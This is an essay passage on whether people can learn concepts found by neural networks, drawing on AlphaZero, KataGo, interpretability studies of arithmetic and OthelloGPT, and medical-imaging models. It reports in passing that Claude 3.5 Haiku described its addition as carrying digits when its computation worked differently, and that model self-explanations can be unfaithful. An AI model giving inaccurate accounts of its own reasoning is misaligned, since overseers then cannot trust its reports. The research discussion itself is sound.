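With a required margin of 1, the answer is *v* = (1, 0, 0), which scores the preferred line higher by 1 and then by 2. The candidate concept is whatever the first neuron responds to. The third neuron is the most active, but it doesn't distinguish the two lines, so it gets no weight. The real method compares each preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different moves, which makes a vector less likely to fit by accident.

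The concepts come from sequences of moves, so they can correspond to plans. But the method can find only concepts that lie along a single direction, and it assumes that one concept is enough to explain each plan.

### Two filters

Many of these vectors represented concepts people already know, or fitted only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only concepts they could teach to another network. For each concept, they collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the same vector separated the preferred line from a rejected one. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

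Other students, trained for comparison on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less than those trained on prototypes. On the concepts that Schut and colleagues show in detail, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes taught a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play would have. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from a limited number of the main directions in human games, and then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games:

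novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions.

For example, take the vector (3, 4). If the only human direction is (1, 0), the closest we can get is (3, 0), with a squared error of 4² = 16. If AlphaZero's direction is (0, 1), the closest is (0, 4), with a squared error of 3² = 9. The novelty score is the difference, 16 − 9 = 7. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

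The novelty filter compares a concept with the games people have played, not with everything they know. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which may give AlphaZero's directions an advantage. A positive score therefore suggests that the concept may be new to people, but it is far from proof.

### A queen that turns away from the attack

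In one of the prototypes, White's queen and rooks, the most powerful pieces, are on the right-hand side of the board, where Black's king is poorly protected. White wins by trapping the king, so most strong players would continue the attack there by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to White's first row so that it and other pieces can move to the left-hand side.

White has no way to break through on the right, and according to AlphaZero's analysis this slow plan is the only one that keeps an advantage. It looks like a mistake because it takes the pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to organise a defence. A grandmaster who studied the position missed the idea and chose the rook capture, believing it was the only way for White to keep the game level.

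Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it. Every part of the plan is familiar to chess players, who know about exposed kings and know that a piece can be more useful elsewhere. But they apparently lacked a sense of when to give up a promising attack and start again on the other side.

### Four grandmasters

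Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn such concepts. The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held a world title. Each of them worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

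| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

(The preprint gave the last score as 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16.)

All four grandmasters did better the second time, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. If the puzzles were equally hard and independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 2% of the time. But the puzzles varied in difficulty, and each player faced only a few.

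The published statistics make the evidence look stronger than it is. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. However the gains were distributed across concepts, those counts imply a standard error of at least about 0.3, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not the 7 implied by the reported figures.

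The published study also describes no control group, so the grandmasters may have learned something more general, such as that these puzzles tend to have quiet, surprising answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players routinely look for such moves anyway. The experiment with networks did include a comparison, and students trained on one concept's prototypes also improved on random positions. People might do the same. At least one participant, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's style well, having co-authored McGrath and colleagues' study.

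A better experiment would divide players into two groups, teach each group different concepts and test everyone on both sets. If the players improved only on the concepts they had studied, general practice could not explain the improvement.

Only AlphaZero's chosen move counted as correct, so a player could lose points on some puzzles despite understanding them perfectly. In one position, AlphaZero took an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that this was "practically definitely a wrong move", because Black could keep playing without risk and hope for a mistake. AlphaZero's training scored all draws equally, however hard they were for the opponent to hold. Another position had several reasonable moves, and Schut and colleagues concede that it made a poor puzzle.

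Players could also gain or lose points in ways that didn't reflect what they had learned. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed an important follow-up with the queen, and failed to find the right move for the same concept in the last round. Other times, grandmasters lost points on the final puzzles despite considering AlphaZero's move. They often mentioned it in their comments but played something else, and Schut and colleagues suggest that they were overthinking.

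Finally, the study used only concepts that another network had been able to learn, so it doesn't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. This filter might have removed some concepts that were too hard for anyone, along with those that were useless or already familiar. Because the student network had the same design as its teacher, the filter might also have kept concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn but a person couldn't.

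Even so, the results are encouraging. A few strong players saw a handful of examples, with no explanation in words, and seem to have got better at finding similar moves in new positions. Someone who has learned a concept should, above all, be able to apply it to new cases. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say they would need a larger one to draw statistical conclusions, which seems right.

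### Familiar concepts with different weights

The grandmasters' comments suggest what they might have learned. They called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one move "not natural". In one line, AlphaZero gave up its queen, usually valued at nine pawns, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. Players know many queen sacrifices, but most lead to an immediate gain. AlphaZero instead kept improving the position of its other pieces.

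Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero weighs familiar concepts differently from human players. It gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it is quicker to switch from one side of the board to the other. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as controlling the centre and getting the king to safety early, and these may limit which ideas they consider.

They also suggest several reasons for the difference. AlphaZero learned against an opponent as strong as itself, while people expect their opponents to make mistakes. People get tired and have limited time, so they often simplify a winning position, whereas AlphaZero has no incentive to win quickly. It can also calculate more, which makes some complicated positions less risky for it than for a person.

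If this is right, much of what AlphaZero has learned and people haven't consists of new combinations of old concepts, and new judgements about when they apply. Schut and colleagues did find statistical links between one of their new concepts and the familiar concept of space. But they note that any description in words will make a concept sound familiar, because the words already exist. They also admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for a given concept have in common, so we can explain each move in ordinary chess terms and still be unable to state the rule that connects them.

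### Positions that amateurs read correctly

In a 2022 study cited by Schut and colleagues, Lan and colleagues examined Go programs similar to AlphaZero. By adding one or two irrelevant stones to a position, they could get a strong program to choose a move that even a beginner would recognise as bad. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding that AlphaZero has the human concepts plus some better ones, as Olah's curve would predict for a system beyond human ability.

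Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played so badly in general that amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned its method and, without a computer's help, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

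The method exploits a basic rule of Go, that a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. An ordinary player can see that the ring is running out of empty points and needs defending, but KataGo plays as though the ring were safe until it is too late to save it.

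KataGo clearly has something that functions like the concept of a group in danger, because it could not play well without it. A person who has this concept can count the empty points next to a group of any shape. Whatever KataGo uses agrees with the human concept in almost all the positions that normally come up in its games, but it can fail in unusual positions where the stones form a ring.

It seems more likely that KataGo learned a good substitute for the human concept than that it has the concept and occasionally misapplies it, as people do when they fall for an optical illusion. The substitute was accurate enough to beat world champions but did not include the simple rule that an amateur would use to check it. A person who loses a ring of stones once can usually learn to count the empty points next time, but Wang and colleagues found that attackers could still exploit KataGo's weakness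 after its developers trained it on positions of this kind.

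## Unfamiliar solutions in arithmetic, board states and medical images

Nobody can follow all of AlphaZero's calculation from a chess position to a move, so researchers have to infer its concepts from examples. On some simpler tasks, they have worked out most of a network's calculation and compared it with how people do the same task. An unfamiliar calculation may contain a concept that people lack, but it may also combine familiar concepts in a new way or respond to cues too faint for people to notice.

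### Adding on a clock

Five hours after 9 o'clock, a 12-hour clock shows 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers and subtracting 12 if the total goes past 12. You can also do the sum with angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input indicated that 57 comes after 56. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and at first it memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right.

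The trained network placed the numbers on circles. Each circle has a whole number *k*, called its frequency, and the number *a* sits at an angle of 360 × *k* × *a* / 113 degrees. The network stores the cosine and sine of that angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. According to Nanda and colleagues, it then adds two angles *x* and *y* with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

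sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.

For 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, these formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the point at 60 degrees.

Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer scores 1 on each circle, but on a circle with *k* = 1 the next number up would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network mainly uses five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, on which consecutive numbers are far apart. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the next number up about −2.

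The network did no better than chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others, so it was using the circles.

The method was a surprise, since a person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also contrasts it with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line. But the method uses angles and repeating waves, which are centuries-old concepts, and people can follow each step once someone points it out.

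### The clock and the pizza

The formulas for adding angles multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A transformer's attention mechanism, which controls how much information passes from one symbol to another, can help with this multiplication. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 59 using fixed attention, which could not help with the multiplication. The network still placed the numbers on circles, but it seemed to combine them by a method nobody had described before.

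This method first averages the two points to get their midpoint. For 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint is at 210 degrees, halfway from the centre to the rim. For 1 and 1, which also make 2, it is on the rim at 30 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that make 2 lie on the same line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, in effect the right slice of the disc, so Zhong and colleagues call this the "pizza" algorithm and the earlier method the "clock".

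The pizza algorithm, unlike the clock, has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other. The numbers 4 and 10 also make 2, but their midpoint is the centre of the disc, where all the lines cross. The midpoint of 1 and 7, which make 8, is the centre too, so it can't be used to tell the two answers apart. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. The network used several circles, which helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one need not be on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A network they classified as a clock got every sum right with three.

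Zhong and colleagues took this to show that small changes in design can lead networks to quite different solutions to the same problem. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disagree in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the original clock and pizza networks and analysed neurons that shared a frequency as a group rather than one by one. In the first layer after attention, both networks produced the same filled disc, as we would expect if both were adding the two points. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

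Networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together did produce a different shape. It was a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps a separate angle for each number. But flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc, so the two shapes are closely related.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that clock and pizza networks do the same thing at a more abstract level, because both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem gives the conditions under which we can recover a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only whole number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows down the answer, and together the frequencies determine it.

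These researchers all agree that the networks place numbers on circles, and disagree only about how the networks combine them. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, networks normally use something like the pizza, and the clock was an explanation that people found natural. This makes the pizza the clearest example so far of a method that people had not described before and now understand. It is not a new concept, though, because it requires only midpoints and lines.

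### How language models add

Unlike these small networks, a language model picks up arithmetic while learning to predict text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three mid-sized models adding numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered correctly 77% to 98% of the time.

The models' activations for a number combined its position on a straight line, which gives its size, with its positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. On the circle of ten, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the position of numbers that end in 5. On the circle of a hundred, the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

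To test whether the helix matters, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced its activations for that number with those the helix formula predicts for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by an average of 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 points when they used the model's real activations. Activations from a formula without circles raised it by only 3.1 points. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, such as whole-number division, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways.

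Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add with the clock algorithm. However, they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into the helix for the sum, the same step that is in dispute for the small networks. They also mention a rival view, that language models have no definite algorithm for arithmetic and use many rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons. The evidence is therefore stronger for how the models represent numbers than for how they add them.

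The helix is also less foreign than it looks. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits repeat in much the same way, since the last digit returns to the same value every ten numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds similar repeating patterns across language models, but the finer arrangement of the numbers depends on factors such as the training data and how the model splits text into pieces. Similarly, in the comparisons of image and language models, the models agreed more on broad categories than on detail.

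### The sum 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One path estimated that the answer was near 92. The other took the last digits, 6 and 9, and looked up that the answer must end in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

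People also memorise that 6 and 9 make 15, and many estimate a sum to check it. But people who learned addition at school usually don't get the tens digit by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. People use that method, but the model had again combined the estimate with the last digit.

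Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and that this was separate from how it learned to do arithmetic. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models' explanations sometimes systematically fail to describe what determined their answers, and tests whether further training can correct this. Without such training, a model asked for its method may describe a familiar human one, which would make the model seem more like people than it is.

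The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" also became active outside arithmetic problems. In one text, the model had to fill in the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal was founded ended in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature applies to new cases and affects the model's output, so it counts as a concept in the modest sense of a reusable grouping. People have no word for it, but they can learn it from a one-line description.

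It is harder to establish whether models also carry the 1 in some form. *MIB* (2025), a set of tests for methods of explaining networks, replaced part of a model's activity during one sum with activity from another. In the first version of the test, only one of the two sums involved a carry, and the model's answer changed as though the replacement had transferred the carry. But in those sums, the tens digit of the answer also changed with the carry. The replacement failed completely on random sums, where the carry and the answer were independent, so the replaced activity had probably represented the tens digit.

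*The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that a model's activations for the same answer digit fall into separate groups depending on the carry, which shows that the activations contain information about the carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier work of this type did not show that models use such information, and raises the possibility that the mechanisms found so far are only incidental to how models add.

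*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on long additions. Most errors came from lining up the numbers wrongly or from borderline carries, where a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and it doesn't. These columns are no harder than others for a child who carries properly, but they would be the hardest for a system that estimates the size of a sum, because the estimate has to be very precise. The carry errors therefore fit the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, although they could have other causes.

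Longer sums are also more likely to contain an error. If a model gets each borderline column wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, it will get a sum with 20 such columns right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

People now understand quite well how language models represent small numbers, but only partly how they add them. The explanations found so far don't require any concept that people would struggle to learn.

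### An Othello board in the wrong colours

Researchers can also miss a familiar concept because they are looking for a slightly different one. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs of their own colour on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses that whether a move is legal depends on the whole board, not just the previous move.

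OthelloGPT is a transformer that learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), it trained on 20 million games in which both players chose legal moves at random. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet more than 99% of its predicted moves are legal.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether the model kept track of the board by probing its activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but more complicated ones recovered the board with high accuracy. This suggested that the model represented the board in a complicated way.

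*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the representation was simple. Neel Nanda, who had also led the clock study, and his co-authors relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes could then easily read whether a square was "mine", "yours" or "empty".

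An imaginary neuron shows why the colours were so hard to read. It outputs 1 if the disc on a given square belongs to the player about to move, and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

| Player about to move | Disc on the square | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| black | black | 1 |
| black | white | −1 |
| white | white | 1 |
| white | black | −1 |

A probe for "mine" gets all four cases right, but a probe for "black" that uses only this neuron gets just two right, because a black disc gives 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Adding a second neuron for whose turn it is would not be enough, because no straight line separates the black cases from the white ones. A more complicated probe could multiply the two neurons' values to recover the colour, which is probably why such probes worked on OthelloGPT.

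The model's grouping makes sense for its task. The rule for legal moves is the same for both players, so a model that tracks "mine" and "yours" needs to learn it only once, instead of learning separate versions for black and white. The researchers could also control the model's predictions by adding vectors to its activations, as though they had changed the discs on the board. This is good evidence that the model uses the code.

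"Mine" and "yours" are very familiar concepts that any Othello player uses. The first researchers had chosen a different human category. Their result is a reason for caution about the fading of human concepts in the later layers of a chess network, since a failed probe may mean only that someone used the wrong labels.

Something similar happened with multiplication modulo a prime. Earlier studies found that networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a method much harder to understand than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this pattern came from arranging the numbers in the order suited to addition.

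The order suited to multiplication comes from the powers of a single number. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 4 by 5, we write them as 3⁴ and 3⁵ and add the exponents to get 9. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ is the same as 3³, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. When the numbers are placed on a circle in this order, the network's activity again involves only a few frequencies, and it multiplies by adding exponents around the circle. Mathematicians already knew this method, but someone had to think of looking for it in the network.

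### One board or many rules?

Researchers still dispute how OthelloGPT works out the board. It may have learned a general procedure for finding trapped discs, or it may rely on many local rules, each handling one small pattern. For example, one rule might mark a player's disc as having changed colour if the opponent has just played next to it and already had a disc on the other side. With enough rules like this for enough squares, a model could be right almost all the time without anything like the general rule in an Othello handbook.

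Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, support the view that models learn the board. They trained seven language models of different types on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. They could match these features to the real board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled examples. But *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) criticizes the earlier Othello studies for not explaining why a representation of the board would emerge.

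*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searched for neurons that follow simple rules, while accepting that the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. This seems to be the best way to reconcile the two sides, since a model can represent the whole board and still compute that representation piece by piece with local rules. Experiments that changed the model's representation of the board show that the representation matters, but they give little evidence of how the model computes it.

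A general procedure would still work in positions that no local rule covers, whereas a collection of local rules could fail there, much as KataGo fails when stones form a ring. People understand what OthelloGPT's board code means, but they only partly understand how the model keeps it up to date.

### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Researchers know the right procedure for arithmetic and Othello, so they can compare a network's procedure with it. But in medicine, a network sometimes makes correct predictions that no expert knows how to make.

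Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients to look for signs of heart disease risk. The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), they report that the networks could also predict a patient's age to within 3.26 years on average and tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing would score 0.5.

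Ophthalmologists can't tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the finding that a model can. Clinicians who trained a model on 84,743 photographs from the UK Biobank soon came close. Their study, *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reports an AUC of 0.93, but the model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on 252 photographs from another hospital. It did especially badly when disease had affected the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp vision, which suggests that the fovea contains some of the relevant information.

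People supplied the labels, so these networks did not need a new concept of male or female. Their ability to tell the sexes apart in the photographs was new, and it may come from combining many weak cues. Suppose some measurement of the retina is, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation larger in men. On its own, it would rank a random man above a random woman only 56% of the time, and a doctor would probably never notice the difference. But the sum of 100 independent measurements like this would do so 92% of the time. Each measurement could be familiar, such as the width of a blood vessel, even though nobody could combine them all by eye.

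### Recorded race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with AUCs from 0.91 to 0.99 on images from several sources. Obvious explanations, such as body mass index, which predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, did not account for this. The networks also succeeded with different parts of the images and with either the fine or the coarse detail removed, so it was hard to say what they relied on.

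Later studies of other images suggest that part of the answer may lie outside the organ doctors are interested in. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* examined MRI scans of the heart and found that a network relied mostly on fat under the skin and on scanning artefacts. The network still did well after the researchers removed the heart from the images, but it did worse when they cropped the images tightly around the heart.

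*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could accurately predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other hospitals. Their predictions of race were much less accurate and did not generalise well. The study's experiments suggest that the networks used a shortcut for race, predicting other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data.

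This kind of prediction also works without images. *Bias in vital signs* used vital signs alone to predict whether patients were recorded as Black or White, with an AUC of 0.74. Matching the patients by age did not remove the effect. Hospital staff already record vital signs, so the model only had to find a statistical pattern in numbers that people can see.

A network that accurately predicts race from medical images may have learned a mixture of body composition, medical history and the way hospitals take the images. Race is a social category with imprecise boundaries, so accurate predictions do not show that the network has discovered a biological category. In these studies, people have identified some possible cues but do not yet understand the chest X-ray result well enough to make the predictions themselves.

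### Signs that ophthalmologists could learn

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried, in four phases, to turn a network's prediction into something doctors could see.

1. They trained a network to recognise sex from retinal photographs.
2. They looked at heat maps and other visualisations of what the network responded to, and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas might differ.
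3. They tested the hypotheses on separate photographs, where nine of the differences were statistically significant.
4. They tested those nine again on another set, and five held up.

In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was also darker. Ophthalmologists already had the concepts needed to describe these signs, but had not known that the signs differ between the sexes.

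The repeated tests matter because people readily see patterns in heat maps. A false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing a test at the usual threshold. If all 14 hypotheses had been false and the tests were independent, there would have been a 51% chance that at least one passed the first test. A given false hypothesis would have only a 0.25% chance of passing two independent tests.

Delavari and colleagues then trained 26 ophthalmologists to use the signs. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than a group of 31 non-experts. After training, they did much better (*p* < 0.001).

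The published effect size, 2.63, means that the average improvement was 2.63 times the typical spread of scores. This is very large, but it doesn't show how accurate the ophthalmologists became. If their scores typically varied by 5 percentage points, for instance, they would have improved by about 13 points, from 50% to 63%. They could therefore have learned something real and still been far less accurate than a good network.

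The study also does not establish how much of the network's method the signs capture. Tests on new photographs can show that male and female retinas differ in these ways, but to show that the network uses the differences, researchers would have to alter the vessels or the brightness in a photograph and see whether the network's answer changed. This distinction matters to someone who wants to know what the network has learned, though it may not matter to a doctor who only wants a useful sign.

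In a follow-up closer to medical use, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, the research group trained networks to recognise sex in eyes with diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. They wanted to find out whether the disease looks different in men and women. The networks did at least as well as earlier ones trained on small sets of photographs, despite having fewer examples. The researchers suggest that the disease may add sex differences that healthy eyes lack, but a comparison between studies is weak evidence for this.

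A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease or another bodily state. Sex is a convenient test case for finding biomarkers because researchers already know each patient's sex, but doctors rarely need a retinal photograph to learn it. Two reviews from 2026 suggest that finding new biomarkers of disease is still mostly a future possibility, at least for the retina. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, by Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, examines systems that search for anything unusual in retinal images without being told what to look for. These systems can find established biomarkers, but they tend to find those with strong contrast and clear outlines. Wittmann and colleagues describe finding new biomarkers as a potential use.

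*Neuroprotection in Early Diabetic Retinal Disease Using Eyedrop Delivery* also expects AI to detect subtle changes that an ordinary examination misses, but calls for tests in large, independent groups of patients before doctors rely on those changes. The signs that Delavari and colleagues found passed tests on new photographs, but the team ran those tests itself. A candidate biomarker would also have to predict how a disease progresses, ideally in studies that follow patients for years.

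## How people can come to understand a machine concept

Some ophthalmologists have learned to tell men's retinas from women's, which no doctor could do before a neural network did it. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's games also seem to have learned something new. Both successes used hand-picked material, so they don't show how many machine concepts people could learn or how best to teach them.

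### Learned and learnable concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two claims. The first, the universality of *learned* concepts, is that all neural systems develop the same concepts once they are large enough, perhaps only if they share an environment or a task. The second, the universality of *learnable* concepts, is that people can understand an AI system's concepts given the right explanation, even if they would never have formed those concepts themselves.

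If machines learn the same concepts as people, then people can understand those concepts because they already have them. But people could also come to understand machine concepts they don't already have. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and the theory of natural latents are about the concepts that systems actually learn, so evidence against them is not evidence that people couldn't learn a machine's concepts. For example, image and language models arrange individual dogs differently, but a person might be able to learn either arrangement.

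Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien only if it matters to a model's computation and people could not understand it however well it was explained. Under their *principle of explanatory optimism*, such concepts are uncommon. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for an intelligent system's behaviour, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Both versions cover only systems within "some explanatory complexity class", which they leave others to define. They do not argue that the principle is true, but present it as a conjecture that research on the inner workings of networks depends on, since there would be little point in looking for a model's concepts if people could not understand most of them.

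### Memory, time and length

The principle is modeled on an idea from computer science, that any general-purpose computer can compute whatever any other can, given enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the physicist David Deutsch, suggest that some minds may be universal in a similar way, able to understand any other mind of the same class.

A person with enough paper could carry out any calculation that a network does, but would still want a summary of it, as would the clerk who spent 463 hours on one insurance premium. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this. Every network comes with one complete explanation of each of its outputs, which is a record of all the arithmetic that led to it. The record even amounts to a proof that the network gives that output for that input, but it is very long and not at all illuminating.

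They therefore require explanations to be short. As a rough standard, they suggest that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of weights in the network and should not depend on the number of possible inputs. This standard is too generous, because it allows explanations that are too long for anyone to read. Suppose a network has 100 billion weights. If the explanation's length in words is the square root of that number, it is about 316,000 words long, and someone could read it in 21 hours. If its length is that number raised to the power 0.9, it is about 8 billion words long, and reading it would take 180 years at eight hours a day. Both explanations meet the standard, because both lengths grow more slowly than the number of weights.

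Some categories have no short explanation. Suppose we toss a coin for each of 1,000 objects to decide whether it belongs to a category. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of these categories can have such a description. A person could memorise the list of members, but it would not help her judge whether a new object belonged.

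A network that used only categories like this couldn't handle new cases either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a network can handle new cases only to the extent that it has picked up regularities, and regularities are what make a shorter description possible. This is a good reply to the worst case, but it doesn't show that people could understand the shorter description. A regularity that takes ten million numbers to state is very short compared with trillions of words of training text, but still far too long for a human reader. Whether people can understand such a regularity depends on whether it breaks up into pieces they can learn one at a time. The regularities in the networks that add on circles turned out to break up this way. Nobody knows yet whether those in a strong chess program do too.

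Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people to use notes, tools and as much time as they need. These aids help with some concepts more than others. A doctor can follow a written argument that is too long to hold in her head, but if she has to look up every case in a table, it is fair to say that the concept is in the table and she hasn't learned it. Time is a more promising aid, since chess players and radiologists spend years learning groupings that no one could learn in an afternoon.

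The weak version of the principle also depends on what counts as "most". An explanation could account for 99% of a model's behaviour and leave out the 1% that somebody is worried about.

### Bridging

Cappelen and Dever start from cases where translation fails because nothing in our language means what the machine's output means. They see two ways to go on. The first, *bridging*, is to understand the foreign content through the closest contents we already have.

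People routinely understand one another without having exactly the same concepts. Frege doubted that two speakers ever attach exactly the same sense to a name, yet they can still use it to talk about the same person. In other cases, one content is part of another. A description of a painting, for example, can convey only part of what the painting shows.

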